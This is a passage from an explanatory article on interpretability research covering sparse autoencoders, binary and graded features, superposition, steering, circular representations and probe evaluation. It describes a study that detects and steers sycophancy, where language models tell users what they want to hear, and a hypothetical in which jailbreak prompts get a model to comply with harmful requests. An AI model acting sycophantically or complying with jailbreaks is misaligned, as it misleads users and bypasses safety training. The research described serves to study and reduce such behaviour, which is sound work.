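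The best SAEs had a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So, at least for those features, the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Raising an SAE's L0 increased recall but reduced precision. The type of SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had poor F1 scores, so a yes/no test can reveal failures that reconstruction error does not.

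The benchmark is limited because real features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard it as a minimum test, since an SAE that cannot recover features from data built to suit it is unlikely to recover them from a real model. Although the scoring ignores feature strength, F1 fell for every type of SAE when the researchers made the strengths more variable, because weak activations are hard to tell apart from interference.

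### Storing and computing yes/no features

Much of the theory of superposition assumes that features take only the values 0 and 1. This simplifies the mathematics and suits logical tasks, in which every statement is either true or false.

Shi and colleagues show how one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, can store two such features, which are read back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only feature 1 is on, $h$ is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is on, $h$ is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both features appear to be off. If each feature is on 1% of the time and they are independent, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout accounts for at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

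A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. The basic building block is a neuron that computes "a and b":

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are on. This depends on each input having only two possible values. If $a$ could be 2, the neuron would output 1 even with $b$ off.

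Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, propose that networks compute many such gates at once by spreading each one over several neurons. They call the set of neurons that computes a gate its code. In their simplest example, neurons 4 and 10 both have a weight of 1 on inputs $x_3$ and $x_6$, a weight of 0 on all other inputs and a bias of −1. Both therefore compute "$x_3$ and $x_6$", and Adler and colleagues call the pair a feature channel.

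Different codes can share neurons. In the same example, neuron 2 belongs to the codes for both "$x_2$ and $x_4$" and "$x_7$ and $x_9$". If $x_2$ and $x_7$ are on and the other inputs are off, neuron 2 computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, although neither gate should be on. But the neurons that belong to only one of the two codes stay at 0, so the next layer can distinguish a complete code from a partial one. Longer codes make this easier.

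To test whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The output had to be "true" if at least one of eight pairs of inputs was on. Each input belonged to exactly one pair. The trained network had clear codes. The pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ used six neurons, and the pair $x_9$ and $x_{13}$ used four. Many neurons were polysemantic. Neuron 4, for instance, served four pairs.

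The network distinguished real pairs from false ones in two ways. First, a false pair activated far less of a code than a real pair did. For example, $x_3$ and $x_4$ belong to different pairs whose codes share two neurons, while $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ are a real pair with a six-neuron code. Second, some other neurons responded when one member of a pair was on without the other, which was evidence against the output being true. The gates were only approximate, because each neuron subtracted an amount learned in training instead of exactly 1.

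The codes were clear enough for Adler and colleagues to recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. For networks trained on enough examples, this almost always gave the complete formula.

A second experiment tested how many codes fit into a layer. Adler and colleagues used 32 inputs, groups of four instead of pairs, and hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to accumulate when the number of groups reached roughly the number of hidden neurons. A simple count helps to explain this. About half of the neurons provide evidence for "true", and about half of the weights in those neurons are positive. With $j$ neurons and $\ell$ inputs, there are therefore about $j\ell/4$ usable positive weights. Each neuron in a group's code needs four of them, so $k$ groups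 can have an average of

$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

neurons each. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 groups, this gives 2. In the trained networks, errors started when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2, and there was no sign of an alternative method taking over.

These results come from small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on tasks designed to be logical, so it is not surprising that a yes/no description suits the inputs and outputs. Training also produced shared codes in the hidden layer even when they weren't needed, which is more informative. The first network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes without overlap.

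Treating features as binary also lets theorists compare the network size needed to store features with the size needed to compute them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that applies when only a few features are on at once. The number of dimensions needed to store $n$ yes/no features grows like $\log n$. But a network of fixed depth and precision that could be set to compute any arrangement of $n$ pairwise "and" gates needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 dimensions for storage and 4,500 neurons for computation. Individual tasks may need fewer neurons, because the bound applies to a network that can be set to perform any task in the family.

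It is still difficult to show that a particular network has learned to compute a gate. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy network on "and" gates and found a similar pattern of readouts when it fixed the first layer at random values. Random neurons respond to many combinations of inputs, and a suitable weighted sum of them can approximate a gate that training never created. Being able to read "a and b" from a layer is therefore weak evidence that later layers use it.

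### Listing candidates before knowing their meaning

Researchers who train a probe have to name a property in advance, such as "this text is in French", so they can only find properties they thought of. An on/off test doesn't need a named property, so it can produce a list of units whose meanings people can investigate afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents without using any information about the latents' effects on the model's output, so those effects could serve as an independent check. If a latent is active on Korean text and also makes Korean words more likely, the agreement is evidence that the latent represents Korean, because training did not optimize for it.

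Such lists contain things few people would have thought to look for. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) randomly sampled 25 latents from five layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their descriptions include references to salt, roofing materials, the "namespace" keyword in computer code, video compression standards and pilots' credentials.

Researchers can also use the list to break down a single token. Grindrod does this for "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only four latents contributed noticeably to this token. Going by their labels, they respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the human body. Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clear. Most tokens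 activate more latents, some of which are hard to interpret.

Sparsity shortens the list of features to examine for a given input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* searched 425,984 SAE latents across 26 layers for the ones that mattered for a task. It compared an ordinary input with an altered one, and only latents whose activation differed between the two could receive a score. That left between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example, or about 3 to 7% of the total. Most of the others were presumably off on both inputs.

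A latent can be in the dictionary without having a meaning, even if the dictionary reconstructs the layer well. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and combining them would reproduce the words exactly. But the columns would reflect the font and the width of the cuts, not the parts of a word's meaning. Many latents do seem interpretable, which is evidence that they have meanings, but this evidence is separate from the reconstruction.

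### Experiments that switch a unit

Two states are also enough for testing whether turning a unit on changes the output. In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, the latent was active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco or red suspension bridges. Anthropic amplified the latent and made the altered model available for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". The model brought up the bridge in response to almost any query, and Grindrod reports that it also identified itself as the bridge.

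This showed convincingly that changing one latent can change what a model talks about. However, the experiment set the latent higher than it would be in normal operation. Grindrod notes that steering has to push a feature above its usual level to have a noticeable effect, and that it often makes the model produce nonsense or repeat the same word. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what the latent does at its ordinary strength.

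Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, ran a switching experiment that used only activation values from the network's normal operation. Their network has to output the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs using only 50 hidden neurons. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. When they trained the network to minimise the squared error, it handled half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When they trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well.

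In this second network, each input activates its own "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. This resembles the feature channels of Adler and colleagues. To test whether the codewords identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input's codeword, for every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length. The largest output was always the one that belonged to the codeword that received the values. So the choice of active neurons, rather than their exact values, determined which output was largest.

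The trained network can also be rebuilt from its codewords and three numbers. One number replaces all the first-layer weights within codewords, another replaces those outside them, and the third scales the output. The rebuilt network's error is only 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that handles half of the inputs and ignores the rest. A record of which neurons belong to which codeword therefore captures most of what training achieved. But it does not determine the size of the output, because inputs of 0.3 and 0.9 turn on the same codeword and the network has to produce a larger output for 0.9.

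## What two states leave out: strength, sign and values with many settings

The gate $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes "a and b" correctly when each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs can also take values in between, an on/off description can give the wrong answer. Suppose values above 0.5 count as on, and both inputs are 0.6. Both inputs are on, so under the on/off description the output should be on too. But the output is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which counts as off.

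| $a$ | $b$ | Inputs at threshold 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | on, on | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | on, on | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | on, off | 0.4 |

Giving the output its own threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that counts 0.2 as on also counts 0.4 as on, although one of the inputs in that row is off. The same problem occurs for any input threshold $s$ between 0 and 1. Two inputs just above $s$ give an output of about $2s - 1$ (or 0 if that is negative), while one input of 1 and one of exactly $s$, which counts as off, give a larger output of $s$. A threshold of zero also fails, because inputs of 0.3 and 0.3 are both on but the output is 0, the same as when both are off.

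### Weak and strong activations

In real dictionaries, a latent's meaning can depend on how strongly it activates. Quirke and colleagues describe a latent in a transcoder for the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, it responds to text inside Python documentation strings. In the bottom 30%, it responds to a wider variety of text, much of which has nothing to do with code. With a threshold of zero, "on" covers both cases. A higher threshold would separate documentation strings from other text more cleanly, but would discard weak activations that the decoder uses to reconstruct the model's computation.

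For some behaviours, researchers want to measure the degree. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They note that previous work often treated SAE features as binary triggers. For each prompt, they had a model write a neutral answer, then three increasingly sycophantic rewrites and three that went increasingly far in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3. Another model's ratings of the answers correlated closely with the intended level (rank correlation of 0.887).

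They then ran the answers through an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A latent $j$ passed their test for sycophancy if its mean activation $\bar{a}_j$ never fell from one level to the next:

$$\bar{a}_j^{(0)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+3)}$$

A latent that is on at all four levels can pass or fail this test, and a record of on and off states would not show which. According to Bohacek and colleagues, steering with the selected latents reduced sycophancy more than the baseline steering methods did. But some latents will pass the test by chance, because four unrelated averages would be in ascending order one time in 24. A mean can also rise because a latent fires on more answers, even if it is equally strong whenever it fires. The result is therefore good evidence that degrees matter, but weaker evidence that individual activations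 encode them.

### Forcing every activation to 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues eliminated weak activations, which can be hard to interpret, by adding a step after TopK that replaces every positive number with 1. They worried that in ordinary SAEs, the exact strength of each latent carries uninterpretable information that evaluations miss because they focus on strong activations.

Their main experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from a component's input $x$ to its predicted output $\hat{y}$. The binary version computes

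$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

As with firing rates, a sharp step doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so Quirke and colleagues used the step to compute outputs and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to update the weights. They trained on SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, usually with 10 billion tokens. On the smaller model, they tried several values of $k$ and ran each with three random seeds.

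To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 latents from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 generated an explanation of each latent from 40 text excerpts on which it was active, spread across its range of activation strengths. The model then used the explanation to distinguish 50 new excerpts with the latent active from 50 without. In the "detection" version, it classified whole excerpts, and in the "fuzzing" version, it classified whether the latent fired on a highlighted token. The latent's interpretability score was the F1 score of these classifications.

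On SmolLM2-135M, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on the fuzzing task in every layer and at every $k$, with each latent weighted equally. But they degraded the language model's predictions more when their outputs replaced the original ones. In layer 9, the most active binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues could not find a meaning for that binary latent.

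Latents that fire often change the comparison. Suppose nine latents each fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth fires on 50% and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.56. When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores this way, the advantage disappeared and the continuous transcoders came out slightly ahead. The weighted score is arguably more relevant for explaining what happens on a typical token, because the latents that fire often will be part of most explanations.

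On the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary transcoder stayed ahead even after weighting, with 0.801 against 0.658 for fuzzing and 0.702 against 0.670 for detection. This comes from a single run, so it may not hold up, but the reversal is established only for the 135M model.

The scores are also somewhat too high. One binary latent for words like "search" and "looking" had perfect scores on both tasks, yet it stayed off at several occurrences of those words. These misses didn't lower its scores because the test used randomly chosen text for its negative examples, and such text rarely mentions searching.

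Binary latents did better at detecting named concepts. Quirke and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise such concepts from the latents. They write that binary transcoders were worse at this before additional fine-tuning and better afterwards, but in their table the binary versions are ahead in three of four layers both before and after fine-tuning.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved the information from weak activations into the busy latents. If so, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, because removing it in one place makes it reappear in another. They say that they can't prove this. Another possible explanation is that the busy latents together represent strength. A continuous latent can contribute its direction at strength 0.3 or 0.9, while a binary latent always contributes the same vector. To represent several strengths, the decoder needs several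 binary latents whose vectors add up. These latents would be on often and have no meaning by themselves. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary coders for most purposes and suggest mixing binary and continuous latents.

### A rival binary autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their autoencoder also has latents that are only 0 or 1. In tests on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, they report no significant difference in reconstruction error compared with several standard SAEs, and no latents that are on for a large share of inputs.

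Two differences in the design help to explain this. First, the autoencoder has no TopK rule, so a latent is on whenever its score is at least zero, and any number can be on at once. A binary coder with $k = 32$ can use only 32 fixed vectors, but this autoencoder can switch on extra latents to represent a strength more precisely. Second, training penalizes frequent firing. For each batch of 512 states, Cho and colleagues calculate the share $p$ of states on which a latent is on, and add $-p\log_2 p$ to the penalty. A latent that is on half of the time adds 0.5, and one that is on 1% of the time adds 0.07. A further penalty applies to latents that switch together.

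The two papers also measured different losses. Quirke and colleagues put the reconstruction back into the language model and checked how much worse the model predicted the next token. Cho and colleagues measured the distance between the original state and the reconstruction. A reconstruction can be close to the original and still lose details that matter for the prediction.

The claim of no significant difference is somewhat overstated, even on the measure it is based on. In all five layers that Cho and colleagues tested, the binary autoencoder's error was 1.25 to 2 times that of a TopK SAE. At layer 14 of the smaller model, its error was 0.04, compared with 0.00003 for a plain ReLU SAE, although the ReLU SAE's latents had lower interpretability scores. The binary autoencoder produced the most interpretable latents in four of the five layers, but their average score was lower than the TopK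 SAE's in all five.

Cho and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what the second state onwards is worth. They combined groups of $C$ binary latents into a single number before decoding:

$$h = \frac{b_0 + 2b_1 + \dots + 2^{C-1}b_{C-1}}{2^C - 1}$$

With $C = 2$, each number can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. At layer 11, going from two values to four cut the reconstruction error by 30%, and going to sixteen values cut it by 40%. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. Cho and colleagues explain that the binary version splits a continuous attribute, such as the amount of red in a colour, into several features, and the extra bits merge them again. A binary code can therefore represent graded information, but it needs more units, so the number of "features" partly reflects how finely the code divides each attribute.

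### Negative values and inhibition

A threshold of zero treats all negative values alike, and so does ReLU. In the three-neuron layer from the beginning, the third neuron's weighted sum was −3.02, and the next layer received 0. It would also have received 0 if the sum had been −0.1. The difference matters when the input changes, because raising the sum by 1 would turn on a neuron at −0.1 but not one at −3.02.

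Other networks pass negative activations on. The MLPs in Llama models multiply two numbers for each neuron, and the product can have either sign. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found two neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help the model add numbers. Neuron 10297 responds when the model adds an even and an odd number, which gives an odd sum. Neuron 1712 responds when it adds two even numbers, which gives an even sum, but its activation is always negative. A threshold of zero would therefore classify neuron 1712 as permanently off. The two neurons' output weights point in almost the same direction, so the negative activation makes them push the output in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed both neurons, the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity.

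A unit that is off can also provide information to later layers. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves that a network can, in general, build a neuron for the absence of a concept, using a negative weight from the unit that detects the concept and some source of positive input. The simplest case is $\text{ReLU}(1 - a)$, which is 1 when $a$ is 0 and 0 when $a$ is 1. The rarer the off state is, the more information it provides. If a unit is on 1% of the time, finding it on provides 6.6 bits of information and finding it off provides only 0.014. If it is on half of the time, each state provides 1 bit.

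But a unit can be off for different reasons. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in image classifiers. Researchers usually study a unit by collecting the images that activate it most. To find out why a unit for bananas ignores a duck's bill, they could instead collect the images that give it the most negative values. In the first layer of Inception v1, these were roughly the strongest activating images with their colours reversed. In later layers they seemed arbitrary, and people could not predict them from the activating images. This isn't surprising, because ReLU discards large negative values, so training does little to make them meaningful.

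Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For each unit $h_i$ in the preceding layer, they multiplied its activation by the slope of the target unit $f$ with respect to it, and added up the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$E^+ = \sum_i \max\!\Big(0, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}h_i\Big), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max\!\Big(0, -\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}h_i\Big)$$

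The difference between total excitation and total inhibition, $E^+ - E^-$, is approximately the target's value before ReLU. An image is maximally tense when both sums are large. For a well-known curve detector in Inception v1, plain patches of colour produced almost no excitation or inhibition. Other images contained a curve with the right orientation in one place and an opposing curve elsewhere, so excitation and inhibition largely cancelled. The detector can be off in both cases, even though only the tense image contains plenty of evidence for and against the curve.

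Some functions need this kind of cancellation, such as "either a or b, but not both". For inputs of 0 or 1, a network can compute this function as $a + b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. When both inputs are 1, $a + b$ gives 2 and the inhibition term subtracts 2.

However, superposition produces the same pattern. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. In the network with 12, each input affected only its own output. In smaller networks, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, because the features shared neurons and the network had to cancel the interference. In the deeper layers of Inception v1, the images with the most excitation and inhibition were often the same for many different units, which suggests interference there too. The method therefore can't reliably separate useful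 inhibition from this cancellation in deep layers.

### Days of the week on a circle

A single number can represent both strength and sign, but some quantities need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the part of the model's state that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found one group each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with the values arranged in order around a circle. When they ranked 1,000 groups by how hard each was to split into simpler parts, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th.

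A circle suits arithmetic that wraps round, known as modular addition. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $\alpha$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Rotating Monday's point (1, 0) by five of these steps, or 257.1 degrees, gives (−0.22, −0.97), which is the point for Saturday, five days later. The same rotation takes Thursday past the end of the week to Tuesday, without a special rule for wrapping round.

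Seven switches, one per day, can also do the calculation. For a fixed shift of five days, the network connects the Monday switch to the Saturday switch, Tuesday to Sunday, and so on. If the shift can vary from one to seven days, it also needs seven switches for the shift and 49 "and" gates, such as "Monday and five days", each leading to the right answer. With coordinates, a variable shift $\beta$ requires four multiplications. Writing $A$ and $B$ for the angles of the day and the shift,

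$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

A layer that uses only ReLU has to approximate these products, so the coordinates also have a drawback. But the switches lose the order of the days, because the patterns for any two days are equally far apart. Monday is no more similar to Tuesday than to Thursday. On the circle, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday.

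Applying the on/off test to the two coordinates doesn't work, because thresholds of zero allow only four patterns for seven days. Friday and Saturday both have two negative coordinates, so "Monday plus five days" would have the same on/off record as "Monday plus four days".

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the day, the researchers replaced the circle coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole state. They also tried points off the circle and found that the angle encoded the day in Mistral 7B. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced points shifted towards Tuesday, which seven on/off switches, one for each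 day, cannot represent.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gets its answer by ordinary decimal addition rather than by rotating around this circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. To show this, they took the relevant part of the model's state on the months question and inserted it into an addition problem. The model then output the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. At the final token, the circle of months or days could be reliably detected only from layers 22 to 25, while the addition takes place at layer 18.

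This finding is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the day at its own token, before the addition. The model can store the input on one circle and calculate with something else. But the finding is a reason not to infer a computation from the shape of a representation.

The decimal calculation needs graded values too. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Neurons that share a period represent the sum as an angle on a circle. The sum 14 is four tenths of the way round the period-10 circle and at the "even" point of the period-2 circle. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The period-2 pair, which includes neuron 1712, is close to a switch because its only settings are odd and even,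 while the period-10 group has to distinguish ten settings.

### Covering a curve with switches

One reply is that enough switches can cover any curve. The best example is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. Its average states for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the part of the state in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

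Ten of the 10 million latents in an SAE-like dictionary cover this curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next at 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at a time, and together the ten reconstruct the curve well. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

The reconstruction depends on how strongly each latent is active. If only neighbouring latents in a row of ten can be on together, two or three at a time, there are 9 + 8 = 17 possible on/off patterns for 150 counts, or about nine counts per pattern. This loss of precision may be modest, because probes trained to read the count from the model's state were typically off by about five characters. On/off states can therefore locate a position on the curve reasonably well, and more latents could make the patterns finer.

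Latents are less good at showing how the model uses the position. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, that rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain distance from the limit. Described with latents, the same operation becomes a large set of separate interactions between position latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity in the explanation a "complexity tax". Latents can still be worth using, since they led the researchers to the curve, and describing a curve directly is only straightforward when researchers already know which quantity varies along it.

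Steering also becomes unreliable. Suppose seven latents point to the seven days on the weekday circle, and the current state is Monday, (1, 0). An experimenter who wants Saturday adds the Saturday latent at strength 1. The result is

$$(1, 0) + (-0.22, -0.97) = (0.78, -0.97)$$

This point lies in the direction of Sunday and is 1.25 times as far from the centre as any real day. To reach Saturday, the experimenter would also have to turn Monday off. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that steering with single latents often fails because it pushes the state off the curve in this way. When they moved Llama 3.1 8B's state gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

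Bhalla and colleagues also show that SAEs often cover curves badly. Ideally, a few latents span the space that contains the curve and are on together for all of its points. In their synthetic tests, this happened only at intermediate sparsity. With too few active latents, the curve broke up into pieces shared among unrelated groups, while with too many, redundant latents fired at every point and became less specific. Different training runs can divide the same curve in different places, which would make the latents look unstable even if the curve stays the same.

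A smooth curve is also an idealisation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal helix to a model's states for character counts. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. When the researchers trained the model to follow the helix more closely, its line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 when they trained it on the task directly.

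On/off records are still useful for finding curves. In a synthetic test with known curves, Bhalla and colleagues reduced every latent to on or off and estimated, for each pair, whether the two were on together more or less often than expected given the other latents. Latents that cover different parts of the same curve tend to exclude one another, while redundant ones tend to fire together. Grouping latents by these relationships recovered the original curves without labels. To draw the curves, however, the researchers used the decoder and the latents' graded activations.

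## The first requirement: a feature must be predictive

Recording a unit's activation more precisely does not give the unit a meaning. A random direction has graded activations too, and they need not correspond to anything. Some researchers therefore also require a feature to be predictive, meaning that its activation carries information about whether a stated concept is present. For a unit $u$ and a concept $C$, the condition is

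$$P(C \mid u \text{ on}) \neq P(C)$$

The right-hand side is the concept's base rate, the share of all inputs that contain it. If 2% of all texts in a dataset are in Korean, but 70% of the texts that turn a unit on are in Korean, the unit is predictive of Korean. For graded activations, Joshi and colleagues write the condition as $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $h$ is the representation and $y$ is what it should predict.

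Taken literally, the requirement that a feature be predictive is very weak. Exact independence is rare, so with enough data almost any unit will be found to predict almost any concept at least slightly. Searching through many units also produces chance matches. If none of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary were related to a concept, about 655 would still pass a test at the 1% significance level. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a unit predicts the concept, using inputs that they did not use to choose the unit.

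### Predicting the input and predicting the output

The concept can be something in the input or something the model is about to do. Suppose a language model receives 100 prompts, 50 of them harmful. It refuses 40 of the harmful prompts and complies with the other 10, which are jailbreaks (prompts worded to bypass its safety training). It answers all 50 harmless prompts. One unit is on for exactly the 50 harmful prompts.

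This unit predicts harmful input perfectly. It also predicts refusal, though imperfectly. The model refuses 80% of the prompts that turn the unit on, compared with 40% of all prompts, but it complies with the ten jailbreaks, which also turn the unit on. A second unit that is on for exactly the 40 refused prompts would predict refusal perfectly but miss a fifth of the harmful prompts. On a dataset without jailbreaks, both units would be on for the same prompts, so nobody could tell which one tracks the request and which tracks the response.

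### Rare concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored latents against artificial features using precision, $P(C \mid u \text{ on})$, and recall, $P(u \text{ on} \mid C)$. These two conditional probabilities can differ greatly when the concept is rare.

Suppose a concept appears in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. A unit is on for 90% of the inputs that contain it and for 1% of the rest. In 100,000 inputs, this gives:

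| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Unit off | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only 90/1,089, or about 8%. The unit is clearly predictive, since the concept is 83 times as common among inputs that turn the unit on as among all inputs. But 92% of the inputs that turn it on do not contain the concept, so naming the unit after the concept would be misleading. The unit could still be useful as a first filter, because someone looking for the concept would have to check 1,089 inputs instead of 100,000.

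A higher threshold may help if the unit activates more strongly when the concept is present. Suppose raising the threshold lowered recall to 60% but left the unit on for only 1 in 10,000 inputs without the concept. The unit would then be on for 60 inputs with the concept and about 10 without it, so precision would rise to 86%.

Despite this problem, the unit scores well on some common measures. With the original threshold, its accuracy is 99%, although its F1 score is only 0.15. Its AUROC is 0.945, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half.

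Neither precision nor recall alone is enough to choose the right concept. If a unit is on for all dogs and nothing else, "animal" gets perfect precision and "brown dog" gets perfect recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether common measures penalise labels that are too narrow or too broad. Accuracy failed both checks, and precision, recall and AUROC failed one each. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both. The failures were mostly due to units and concepts being rare. When both were present on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the check for labels that were too broad.

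### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a linear probe to predict it from a layer's activations. The probe's weights define a direction, so training a probe is one way to find a unit. Because training selects this direction to predict the concept, a high score is less impressive than it would be for a unit that wasn't trained to match it.

A powerful enough probe can also learn to compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves everything about its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. They proposed to measure this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Their main task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech, using the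 activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same everywhere, so every occurrence of "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. An MLP probe was no better than a linear one at the real task, but it was much better at memorising:

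| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because the word's identity is easier to read there.

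That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. They assume that the representation cannot contain the random labels, so the probe must learn them itself. But the labels depend on the word, and the representation contains the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because two of its results conflict. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 percentage points less than on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore result from the layer as well as the probe.

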